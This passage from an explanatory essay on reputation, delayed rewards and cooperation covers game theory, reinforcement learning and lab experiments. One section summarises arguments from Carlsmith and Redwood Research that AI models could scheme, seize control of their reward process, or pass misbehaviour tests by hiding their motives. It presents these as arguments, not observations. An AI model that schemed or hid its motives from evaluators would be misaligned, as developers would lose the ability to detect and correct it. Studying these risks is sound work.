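The second theory is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose a merchant runs out of stock and another can help, which costs the helper 1 and benefits the recipient by 3. The two will probably never meet again. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998 that strangers could use "image scoring", in which helping earns a good score, refusing earns a bad one, and merchants help only those with good scores.

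The weakness appears after a few encounters:

1. Merchant B refuses to help a merchant with a good score, so B's score becomes bad.
2. Merchant C meets B and refuses to help, as the rule requires. C's score becomes bad too.
3. Merchant D meets C, sees only the bad score, and refuses.

C saved 1 by punishing B but lost help worth 3, so it would have done better to help B. If every merchant reasons this way, cheats get as much help as anyone else and have no reason to stop. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) therefore describes image scoring as evolutionarily unstable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) traces the problem to missing context, since a refusal affects the score in the same way whether it punishes a cheat or exploits an honest merchant.

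The score can include this context if it depends on the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four rules that all reward helping a merchant in good standing and penalise refusing one, but differ in how they treat encounters with a merchant in bad standing.

| Rule | Helping a merchant in bad standing | Refusing a merchant in bad standing |
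|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under simple standing or stern judging, C keeps its good reputation after refusing B, so D helps C. Shunning also uses context, but C gets a bad reputation whether it helps or refuses B. Context therefore protects C's reputation only if the rule treats justified refusal as good behaviour.

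Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a larger set of rules that could also depend on the donor's own reputation, and identified eight that sustain cooperation. These "leading eight" include simple standing and stern judging. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that all eight can be stable when reputations are almost always visible and the discount factor exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio of helping, which is 1/3 here. A delay in updating reputations again acts like heavier discounting. If each merchant gives and needs help once a round and has a discount factor of 0.9, the damage to its reputation must come within ten rounds to deter an unjustified refusal.

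These rules assume that everyone shares the same view of each merchant. If D thought B was in good standing, C's refusal would look like cheating to D, even under stern judging.

### What a new partner needs to see

Records can also provide context without assigning anyone a reputation. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which patient players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, each player sees a small sample of the partner's past encounters. A few players follow fixed rules whatever the payoffs, and many earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers fail when such players are present.

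Heller and Mohlin set the payoff from mutual cooperation to 1 and from mutual defection to 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g and its partner gets −l. The original merchants earn 15 each if both are honest and 2 each if both exaggerate, so g = 5/13 and l = 2/13. In the original units, exaggerating earns a merchant 5 more if its partner is honest and 2 more if its partner exaggerates. It reduces an honest partner's earnings by 15.

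| What a new partner sees in at least two past encounters | When cooperation can last | These merchants |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's own actions | g < l | No, since 5 > 2 |
| Whether both sides were honest | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes, since 5 < 7.5 |
| What both sides did | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes, since 5 < 7.5 |
| What the merchant did when its partner was honest | always | Yes |

A record of actions alone fails because it gives merchants the wrong incentives to punish. A merchant that has often exaggerated will probably do so again. Exaggerating against such a merchant gains only 2, compared with 5 against an honest one, but damages one's own record equally. Partners would therefore be more inclined to be honest with a habitual exaggerator than with an honest merchant, and always exaggerating would be the most profitable strategy.

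A record of conflicts works better, even though it shows only whether both sides were honest, not which side cheated. An encounter with a cheat counts as a conflict whatever the merchant does, so exaggerating against a cheat does no further harm to the merchant's record.

Conflicts can spread because each one appears on the victim's record as well as the cheat's, and future partners can't tell which of them cheated. An exaggeration gains 5 and each retaliation costs the cheat 15, so the chance of retaliation must be at least 1 in 3 to deter cheating. At that rate, each exaggeration leads to about two-thirds of another one on average, and the chain of retaliation dies out. If exaggerating gained more than 7.5, the required chance would exceed one half, each exaggeration would cause more than one other on average, and cooperation would collapse.

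A record that shows only how a merchant treated honest partners can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because it leaves out justified retaliation, though everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. To keep such a record, a platform would have to check that the other party had acted honestly before publishing a complaint about a merchant.

### Who holds an AI agent's reputation

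All of these models attach a record to something that persists and is worse off when the record worsens. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that language-model agents do not meet this condition. It lists eight requirements for reputation to work. The agent must have a lasting identity that is hard to replace, behave consistently and interact repeatedly. Its conduct must be visible, and both the agent and its community must remember it. A bad record must hurt the agent, and others must learn from its punishment.

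According to Hu and colleagues, an operator can replace each part of an agent separately. The operator of a merchant agent could change its model, prompt, tools and memory overnight and keep its name and five-star rating. An operator could also abandon a badly rated agent and start an identical one under a new name, or someone could copy a trusted agent's behaviour and alter the copy. Hu and colleagues add that the model's weights do not change during use, so a punishment recorded only in its context has no effect once that context is cleared.

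This last point is the weakest part of the argument. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the merchants responded to a lower rating when a note about it stayed in their memory, and developers can also use complaints in training. The reputation models require only that whoever chooses the behaviour earns less when the record gets worse. They do not require a player to have a body or feel pain, although Hu and colleagues suggest that reputation needs this to work.

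Swapping parts is a more serious problem, but its effect depends on how often it happens. Wolitzky describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and its type can be randomly redrawn without customers noticing. If this happens every period, customers can't use past quality to predict future quality, so the firm never makes an effort. If it never happens, steady effort isn't an equilibrium either, because a firm with an excellent record can safely relax. If it happens occasionally, a competent firm always makes an effort in at least one equilibrium, provided the cost of effort is low enough. Occasional model updates might therefore support a reputation, but a record would be meaningless if the model changed constantly.

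However, operators can choose when to swap, and may do so when a rating is highest. In Mailath and Samuelson's extension to a market for brand names, some inept firms buy good names and deplete their reputations.

Reputation could instead be attached to the operator. The operator chooses the model and the prompt, loses sales when ratings fall, and can't escape its debts by restarting a program. In the terms of the first theory, the operator is the long-lived player and the choice of agent is one of its actions. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They argue that it becomes less effective as agents delegate to other agents, because the person held responsible may have had little control, and that it fails for agents that nobody operates. They also discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI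 systems run, which would guarantee a responsible owner. They think this changes who is liable without giving the agent itself a reputation.

Hu and colleagues prefer to monitor agents and restrict them in advance. As part of this, they would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration and reset its reputation whenever a component changes. That would stop an operator from transferring a good rating to a worse agent, but a model retrained every five hours, as Cursor's can be, would never build up much of a record. Attaching the record to the operator avoids this problem, so long as opening a new operator account is costly. They cite Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's result that when new identities are free, no equilibrium does better than one in which newcomers must first "pay dues" by accepting worse treatment.

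### One model behind many names

The opposite problem arises when one model acts under many names. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few AI providers that each advise many clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. Clients follow the advice and meet each other at random, without knowing which provider advised the other side.

Shared advice can produce cooperation without any record. In one prisoner's dilemma, a large provider advises 90 per cent of the clients and a small rival advises the rest. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet each other. The rival tells its clients to defect, so they exploit the large provider's clients. The rival's clients receive an average payoff of −0.4, compared with −2.3 for the large provider's clients.

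When the game repeats, providers can punish a rival for departing from an agreed pattern, but they must first identify that rival. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this attribution problem with a heist. A planner, a burglar and a driver must each blame one of the others, and all go free if each is blamed exactly once. Each of three providers advises 80 per cent of the clients in one role and 10 per cent in each of the other two. The providers agree that every burglar should blame the driver. If 1 per cent of burglars blame the planner instead, everyone can see that some provider broke the agreement, but any of the three could have done it.

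The solution is to investigate one provider at a time. Suppose the first one advises 10 per cent of burglars. At secret, random times, it runs a test by telling all its burglars to blame the planner. If another provider is cheating by 1 percentage point then, 11 per cent of burglars will blame the planner. The provider under investigation could not have caused that alone, so the others clear it and investigate the next. If it is the one cheating, the others will see departures more often than the agreed rate of testing can explain, and they will punish it for a fixed period.

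If review windows are long enough and providers are sufficiently patient, this method can come close to any feasible outcome that gives each provider more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Each provider then has little to gain by cheating. Rivals never learn which model advised a particular client, but they need to know what share of clients each provider advises, or at least how likely each possible share is. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a shift of 11 percentage points was too large for one provider to have caused.

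## Learning theory: what late rewards change and what they leave alone

In most models of repeated games and reputation, the players know what each action will earn them. A learning agent has to find this out from its rewards. Late rewards slow its learning, but they change what it eventually learns only if something else changes along with the timing.

### When every reward is equally late

Take a single merchant agent that learns by trial and error, in a market where nobody else is learning. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. If a policy earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted total is:

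V = r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

Now suppose that every reward arrives d periods late and nothing else changes. Each term gains a factor of δ^d, so the new total is:

δ^d r₀ + δ^(d+1) r₁ + δ^(d+2) r₂ + … = δ^d V

Delaying every reward by the same number of periods multiplies each policy's discounted total by the same positive number, so the policies' ranking stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a lag of 20 periods, that number is about 0.82. A policy worth 1,500 falls to about 1,227, and one worth 1,000 falls to about 818.

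The lag has to be the same for every reward. In real marketplaces, complaints tend to lag but sales do not. If a false listing earns an extra 5 immediately and costs 5.5 when the complaint arrives, the cost outweighs the gain only if the complaint arrives within nine periods. The same effect limits the tolerable lag in repeated games. A developer can avoid it in training by discounting each cost from the date of the act instead of the date of the complaint. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) use this idea in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* to convert decision problems with delays into problems without them, writing that costs can come later "as long as they are discounted properly".

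Actions that take effect late, unlike costs that arrive late, can lower the best attainable result. Suppose demand switches between raincoats and sun hats with a 90 per cent chance each day, and a merchant earns 1 each day it advertises the right product. If only its earnings are late, it can still earn 1 a day. If its advertisements take m days to appear, it has to guess what demand will be by then. A formula from *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives average earnings of (1 + 0.8^m)/2, which is 0.9 for a delay of one day, 0.76 for three and 0.55 for ten. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that lengthening this kind of delay never helps, because an agent with a shorter delay could always ignore its fresher information and imitate one with a longer delay.

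### How much slower learning becomes

Researchers usually measure slow learning by regret, the total amount by which a learner's rewards fall short of those from the best policy. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common class of algorithms that assume untested options are good until the evidence suggests otherwise. They found that delayed feedback adds a separate term to regret, which depends on the expected delay and the size of the problem. If the delay adds 1,000 points of regret in total, that averages 10 points per episode (one complete run of a task in training) over the first 100 episodes, but only 0.01 over 100,000. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) also finds an added term, in a harder setting where losses can change in any way from episode to episode. Its algorithms process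 each episode once the losses arrive and otherwise work as before.

In these results, the learner knows which episode each late reward belongs to. Learning can be much slower if one reward arrives at the end of a long series of acts. A common method, temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of each step from the estimate for the next step, so the final reward affects the estimates for early steps only after it has changed those for later ones. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this method needs to correct its early errors grows exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed.

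Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that moving rewards to other points in the series, without changing the total, does not change which policies are best. Their method moves rewards earlier by training a neural network to predict the final total and rewarding each act with the change in that prediction. If the predicted profit for the month falls from 100 to 94 after a false listing, the merchant immediately gets a reward of −6. On artificial tasks, this method was exponentially faster than several standard ones. A learner may still fail to find the best policy, and they note that their own method could settle at a stable point that is not optimal.

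### Rewards that arrive after the episode ends

Suppose the merchant posts one listing a day. An honest listing earns 15, and a false one earns 20 but brings a fine of 10 after a lag. Without discounting, an honest listing earns 5 more than a false one, as long as the fine arrives.

If the developer trains the merchant in episodes of 30 days and the lag is 21 days, only false listings from the first nine days lead to a fine. A merchant that always exaggerates pays an average fine of 3 per listing, so it earns 17 a day, more than an honest one. A merchant that can track the date does best by being honest for nine days and exaggerating for the remaining 21. With a lag of less than 15 days, always being honest would earn more than always exaggerating.

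Repeating the 30-day episode a million times would not correct this. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* that feedback that arrives after the last round cannot affect the learner's actions. The developer would have to lengthen the episode or count the late fines against it before updating the model.

### Credit for the wrong act

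*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) considers learners whose rewards arrive late, in pieces and partly without labels showing which act earned them. Without those labels, a learner can conclude that the worse act is the better one. Suppose our merchant exaggerates on a random half of its days and credits each day's gains and losses to that day's listing. The fines are for listings from three weeks earlier, so they fall on half of all days, whether or not the merchant exaggerated that day. Exaggerating appears to earn 20 − 5 = 15 on average and honesty 15 − 5 = 10, when exaggerating actually earns 10 and honesty 15.

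More data would only make this merchant more confident in the wrong answer. The error would shrink if the merchant kept to one policy for months at a time, because most fines for exaggeration would then arrive while it was still exaggerating.

Vague credit does less harm than misplaced credit. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that learned the video game Pong from wins and losses alone. If it returned the ball correctly in frame 50 but missed in frame 150 and lost, the training rule discouraged both moves. But a correct return makes winning slightly more likely, so over many games the rule encouraged good returns more often than it discouraged them. The vague credit slowed learning but didn't misdirect it, and after roughly 200,000 games the program was slightly better than the game's built-in player.

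Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve credit for a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls it the shared bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that it is harder for agents that take many turns than for models that only reason. A single score for the whole task does not show which steps helped, while comparisons of individual steps are more precise but noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, weighting them at each step according to how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. On simulated household and shopping tasks, this approach had the highest average success rates of the methods compared.

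### A later judge who knows more

Suppose buyers rate falsely described jackets 4.6 stars on average on the day of delivery, and honestly described ones 4.4. After the first storm, the average for the falsely described jackets drops to 2.1, while the honestly described ones still get 4.4. A merchant will learn to exaggerate if it learns from the delivery-day ratings, and to be honest if it learns from the ratings after the storm.

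The difference comes from what raters know when they rate, not from how long the ratings take to arrive. If the platform held the delivery-day ratings for three weeks before releasing them, the merchant would still learn to exaggerate. Experiments that train models on later or forecast judgements therefore need to separate the effect of what the judge knows from the effect of when the judgement arrives.

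### Time to influence the judge

A delay also gives an agent time to influence whoever will judge it. If the fine of 10 follows immediately, exaggerating earns 20 − 10 = 10 and honesty earns 15. But if the fine comes three weeks later, the merchant could first spend 2 on vouchers that persuade four out of five unhappy buyers not to complain. Its expected fine would fall to 2, so exaggerating would earn 20 − 2 − 2 = 16, more than honesty.

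The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more serious version of this point in the report *Scheming AIs*. A model that cares only about its reward within a month-long episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if that paid off within the month. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the danger depends on how much the agent can do before the reward arrives. An AI rewarded after building a single training environment would probably not have time to take control first, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might. These arguments are about what such systems would have reason to do and are not based on observing systems do it.

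### Other learners that adapt in the meantime

So far, only the merchant has been learning. When others are learning too, the best action may have changed by the time a reward arrives.

Suppose each day a merchant exaggerates about either its jackets or its kettles, and an inspector has time to test only one of the two. The inspector wins a point from the merchant by testing the product the merchant exaggerated about, and loses a point to the merchant otherwise. This game is equivalent to Matching Pennies. In its only equilibrium, each side picks each product with equal probability, because either side could exploit a predictable opponent.

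A standard learning rule, Follow the Regularized Leader, adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the better one, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far. If both sides use this rule, their choices cycle. The inspector tests more jackets, the merchant switches to kettles, and the inspector then tests more kettles. A variant called optimistic Follow the Regularized Leader counts the latest result one extra time, as a forecast of the next round. With no delay, this brings both sides to the equilibrium.

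Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, prove that a delay of even one round makes the optimistic rule diverge in this game. Let m be the delay in rounds, n the number of extra times the rule counts the latest result it has seen, and η the learning rate, which sets how strongly it responds to each result. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by approximately:

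exp[(m − n + ½)(2η)²]

A delay therefore pushes the two sides outwards and a forecast pulls them back in. With a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Delay (m) | Extra weight on the latest result (n) | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | grows by 0.5% a round |
| None | 1 | shrinks by 0.5% a round |
| 1 round | 1 | grows by 0.5% a round |
| 1 round | 2 | shrinks by 0.5% a round |

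At these rates, the distance doubles or halves about every 139 rounds. The remedy is to give the latest result an extra weight of m + 1, one for each of the m missing results and one for the next round. The formula applies to a simplified version of the game in which strategies need not be probabilities, but Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they were. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a delay of four rounds, play moved away from the equilibrium with extra weights of 3 and 4 and converged to it with extra weights of 5 and 6.

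To guarantee low regret with extra prediction, the players must reduce their learning rate by a factor of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 15 for a delay of four rounds and 66 for ten. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) gives an upper bound on convergence time in a related class of games. If the rule corrects for the delay and forecasts only the next round, this bound grows with the fifth power of the delay, so doubling a long delay multiplies it by about 32. If the rule forecasts further ahead, doubling the delay multiplies the bound by only a little more than 4.

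These rules need a fixed delay, or at least a known maximum. Esposito and colleagues have since found an algorithm for delays that vary and are unknown in advance. It keeps each new choice close to several earlier ones, including those whose results have just arrived. When both players in a zero-sum game use it, their total regret stays below a limit that depends on how many results are missing at once, not on how long the game lasts. Their average play therefore approaches the equilibrium. If results reach the two players at different times, the players must tell each other which results have arrived.

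Against an opponent who uses some other method, the algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the sum of the number of rounds and the total delay. Over 10,000 rounds, that square root is 100 without delay and 200 if every result is three rounds late. Average regret per round still approaches zero with a fixed delay like this, but the guarantee no longer ensures this if the lag grows in proportion to the length of the game.

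The inspector game has the same equilibrium with and without the delay, which affects only whether a given learning rule reaches it. The delay can matter here because the best choice depends on what the other side is doing, as it also does for firms whose pricing software responds to rivals. In the original payoff table for two merchants, by contrast, exaggerating earns at least 2 more in each round whatever the other merchant does, so two merchants that used any of these rules without conditioning on past play would learn to exaggerate under any fixed delay.

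### Slow loops around fast ones

Many agents learn in more than one loop. A merchant agent might adjust to clicks every day, while its owner decides once a quarter whether to keep it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a slow loop can correct a fast one. The fast loop learns from plentiful but imperfect measures such as clicks, while the slow loop depends on real outcomes such as bankruptcy or death, which carry very little information. A bankrupt company gets one bit of feedback on what may be billions of decisions, too little to tell which ones were wrong. But across many companies, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors.

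Gwern's clearest example is a group of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. During matches, the agents learned quickly from points for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, a slower process replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones and adjusted how much each agent valued the different events. This kept the learning directed at winning, because an agent that collected many points but kept losing matches by neglecting its team would be replaced.

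Selection of this kind needs accurate copying. Gwern argues that companies improve slowly because even a very successful one cannot reproduce itself, whereas software can make exact copies of itself or other software. Suppose that half the agents on a marketplace exaggerate, a fifth of the exaggerators lose their contracts each quarter, and owners replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. About 10 per cent of agents would be exaggerating after ten quarters and about 1 per cent after twenty, even if no agent learned anything.

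However, the slow loop that eliminated the obvious exaggerators can only remove behaviour that it detects, and it could promote subtler exaggeration. If another 1 per cent of agents exaggerated only about features that buyers never check, they would attract no complaints. If their extra sales led owners to copy them 10 per cent more often each quarter than honest agents, they would outnumber the honest agents after 50 quarters.

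Redwood Research describes a similar danger using what it calls the behavioural selection model. In this model, a motive gains influence over an AI's behaviour if the actions it leads to cause training, or the developers, to select it. ("Motive" here is shorthand for the outcomes that an agent's choices tend to promote.) Three kinds of motive could all lead to highly successful behaviour in training:

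- Fitness-seekers aim at selection itself, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at selection as a means to something else, such as long-term power.
- Other agents have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high rewards.

Agents of all three kinds might behave alike in training and differently afterwards, so developers would want to tell them apart. One test is to openly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain or reject it. But an "influence-seeker", a fitness-seeker that aims to remain in use, would refuse to avoid detection. If the developers keep rejecting agents that accept, they may be left with influence-seekers as well as safe agents. Redwood Research therefore warns developers against training too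 closely on their own tests for misbehaviour.

Whether a slow loop corrects behaviour or encourages concealment depends largely on whether agents can manipulate its signal. An agent playing Quake cannot easily fake a win, and a company cannot easily fake solvency for ever. But an agent can more easily mislead a developer who inspects it, and even real profits are an imperfect measure of honesty. The feedback can also arrive very late, since a large company can take decades to fail, as Gwern notes of the retailer Sears.

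Both essays offer arguments, not findings about the motives of deployed agents. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge, and expects real agents to have mixed motives. It also says training might weaken schemers, because they would need to remember that selection is only a means to another goal. This reasoning could fade if it never affected what they did in training.

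### Do longer episodes produce longer-range goals?

If short episodes teach an agent to ignore late consequences, longer ones might teach it to take more of them into account. Carlsmith asks whether they could also give it goals that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on month-long episodes has learned from consequences up to a month away, but nothing that happens later can have affected its training. Whatever the length of the episode, training will penalise the model if it sacrifices reward within the episode for the sake of something later.

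Even so, Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make longer-range goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained this way would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and both could support a goal without a time limit. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he does not know how to justify it. He sees no clear reason why a goal limited to five minutes would be simpler for training to produce than one limited to a month.

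An agent might also care about only part of an episode. Language-model training commonly gives a single reward at the end and credits it equally to every action. Redwood Research points out that an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action would then usually behave just like one that cares about the whole episode. The agent with the narrower goal might be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize control and the agent might find it harder to collude with itself across actions.

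Very long episodes are also impractical. A developer who wanted an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year would have to wait a year for each round of results, and running a thousand copies at once would not shorten the wait. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that this problem will push developers to build agents from trained models without training them directly on the long-term goal. Alternatively, a developer could reward short-term behaviour that an assessor judges likely to produce good long-term results. The model might then learn to pursue those results, or to impress the assessor.

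Early assessments may also fail to distinguish between goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose behaviour seems likely to make a company successful in three years. An assessor today may be unable to tell whether the behaviour will also cause great harm to others, but a reward based on what happened over those three years could take that harm into account.

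## Laboratory experiments with people: delay, speed and noisy signals

In theory, releasing noisy signals in blocks of 100 raises the best payoff for our two merchants from 10 to 14.7 each. Evdokimov and Rahman ran the most direct test of whether real players would come close to that.

### Holding back a noisy signal

In the experiment, 248 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota played in anonymous pairs and were paid according to their results. Each student pressed an orange button to cooperate or a purple one to defect, and could switch at any time. Periods lasted 0.15 seconds, so an average match of 700 periods took less than two minutes. Students learned their earnings only at the end of the session. Until then, they saw only the shared signal, a line on the screen that moved up or down one step each period. If both players cooperated throughout, the line rose by about 50 steps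 in 100 periods. If either defected throughout, the line ended, on average, where it had started.

One group watched the line move live. Another saw nothing for 15 seconds and then got the signals for the whole block of 100 periods. Both groups had to press "continue" after every block, so they had the same breaks. Two more groups played under the same conditions, but before each block they told their partner how much of the time they would cooperate and how they would respond in the next block if the line finished above or below a number they chose. A fifth group watched the line live, but with periods of one second.

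The table combines Evdokimov and Rahman's estimates of each effect, on the assumption that stating plans helps equally with and without delay. The last column repeats the theoretical payoffs for comparison.

| Condition | Students | Time spent cooperating | Payoff per period | Best payoff in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 64 | 56% | 9.9 | 10 |
| Delayed | 46 | 46% | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Live, with plans | 44 | 67% | 11.3 | 10 |
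| Delayed, with plans | 52 | 57% | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| Live, slow | 42 | 53% | 9.6 | 10 |

Delay lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points (margin of error roughly 3 to 17). Stating plans raised it by about 11 points, and slowing the game down had no detectable effect. The theory was wrong in both directions. Students who saw live signals and exchanged plans earned significantly more than its limit of 10.

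This 2014 working paper seems never to have been published in a journal. Piotr Evdokimov's page on RePEc, an index of economics research that authors update themselves, lists several later articles but not this one. There also seems to be no independent replication. Evdokimov and Rahman do report an earlier pilot with 66 people, who saw a noisy running total of their own earnings instead of a shared signal. Delay made players worse off in the pilot too.

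*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals and found a significant effect in the same direction in 11, which gives some idea of how far to trust a result like this one. Chance alone would produce eight of the original results less than 1 per cent of the time, and seven of those eight replicated. The delay effect also meets the 1 per cent threshold, but it rests on only six sessions with delay, and the paper has not been through the journal review that those 18 had.

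### Why the delay hurt

In both groups without plans, players cooperated more after a good block, and they responded about as strongly to delayed signals as to live ones. Evdokimov and Rahman estimate that a line that finished 50 steps higher led a player to cooperate about 24 percentage points more in the next block with live signals, and about 27 points more with delayed ones.

Much of the difference was present from the start of a match. Players make their first choice before seeing any signal about their new partner, so it can depend only on their expectations and what happened in earlier matches. Delay reduced the share of time that both players cooperated by 8.9 percentage points. Among pairs that started the same way, the estimated reduction was 4.4 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. First choices accounted for about three-quarters of the increase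 in mutual defection.

One possible explanation is that people don't find the strategy that makes delay useful, which is to cooperate for 15 seconds without any news and then punish only a clearly bad block. Another is that they understand the strategy but doubt that their partner will follow it. Evdokimov and Rahman lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that live signals help players show their intentions and learn what kind of partner they have. They also point to the Joint Executive Committee, a nineteenth-century US railroad cartel that gave its members figures every week instead of holding them back.

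The results from the groups that exchanged plans complicate this. Their messages could express something close to the rule that theory recommends, such as cooperating fully unless the line finishes below 26. Yet with delay, these students earned about 10 each, far short of 14.7 and less than students who exchanged plans and watched the line live. If doubt about the partner were the only obstacle, we might expect them to have done much better with delay than without it. But the plans weren't binding, so students could reasonably have doubted that their partners would follow them.

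A cleaner test would remove doubt about what the partner will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew would cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. A similar experiment could add delayed signals. If people still cooperated less with the delay, even though they knew the robot would follow the right rule, doubt about their partner could not be the reason.

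Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found a similar gap between theory and behaviour when players received noisy signals whose errors were correlated to a degree that depended on the players' actions. In theory, such signals can sustain cooperation. Many players took the correlation into account, yet they cooperated no more than a control group with independent signals, because the control group was more forgiving. People with poor information may partly make up for it by being lenient, which leaves less room for better-designed information to improve cooperation.

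Students who watched the line live started each block cooperatively, cooperated less as the block went on, and recovered at the start of the next. Those with delayed signals showed no such pattern. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that players with live signals tolerated some fall in the line, defected for the rest of the block once it had fallen too far, and cooperated again when the next block began. So delay prevented some mid-block reactions to noise, as the theory predicts, but players with delayed signals began from a lower level of cooperation.

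### Seeing a defection and answering it at once

Theory and experiment agree much better when players get accurate information. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted exactly 60 seconds. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and saw their partner's switches almost instantly. In a second version, they chose once in each of eight 7.5-second steps and saw their partner's choice only at the end of the step. In a third, they made one choice for the whole minute.

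Two players who cooperated throughout earned 10 each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The payoffs for defecting alone and for both players defecting varied. The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated from the thirteenth game onwards, when behaviour had largely settled.

| Payoff to a lone defector | Payoff if both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
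| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games, because the players know when the game will end and can reason backwards from the last moment, as in the chain-store game. But in the continuous version, the median pair reached full cooperation within five seconds and kept cooperating until the last few seconds.

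Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a patient player risks. A player who cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects as quickly as possible, loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible reply to that partner. Here x is the payoff to a lone defector, y is the payoff if both defect, and τ is the reaction time as a share of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4 and the median reaction time of 0.62 seconds, the risk is about 0.12 points in a game worth 10. With steps of 7.5 seconds, it is 1.5 points, which gives players a much stronger reason to defect first.

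A further test divided the minute into between 2 and 60 steps. Cooperation did not develop with 2 or 4 steps. It rose as the steps got shorter and came close to the continuous level with one-second steps. This is good evidence that slower reactions to accurate news reduce cooperation. It doesn't show which kind of slowness is responsible, because a longer step both delayed the news and locked the player's own choice.

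Noise probably explains why speed mattered so much here and not in Evdokimov and Rahman's slow condition. A student who sees a defection can respond in 0.62 seconds, but one who sees only the line gets about four signals in that time, which provide very little evidence of whether the partner has defected.

### A middle speed, but only with talk

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model of two colluding firms predicts that collusion is easiest to sustain when the firms can react at an intermediate speed. *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested this prediction with 288 students at Tilburg University, using a simplified version of the model.

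Each player produced either 3 units (cooperation) or 4 (defection). Each could expect a profit of 2 per period if both produced 3, and zero if both produced 4. If only one defected, the defector could expect a profit of 4 and the other player a loss of 1. Players saw only a noisy price. One player's defection lowered it by 1 on average, but chance alone moved it by at least that much 44 per cent of the time.

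The experiment locked students' quantities for one, two or three periods, and the students saw the prices at the end of each lock. Bigoni and colleagues chose the parameters so that collusion was an equilibrium only with a lock of two periods. Half of the students could chat freely for two minutes before each match.

| Quantities locked for | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Joint cooperation before the first defection, with chat |
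|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 periods | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 periods | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without chat, speed made no significant difference. With chat, initial cooperation lasted about twice as long at the middle speed (a two-period lock), but overall rates of cooperation did not differ significantly. Matches at the middle speed happened to be longer, which can lower the average rate, because cooperation tends to decline over a match, but also gives initial cooperation more time to last. After adjusting for match length, Bigoni and colleagues estimate that cooperation was 11 percentage points lower with a one-period lock than with a two-period lock, and 13 points lower with a three-period lock. The middle speed's advantage in the length of initial cooperation shrank after the adjustment and was no longer significant compared with the one-period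 lock.

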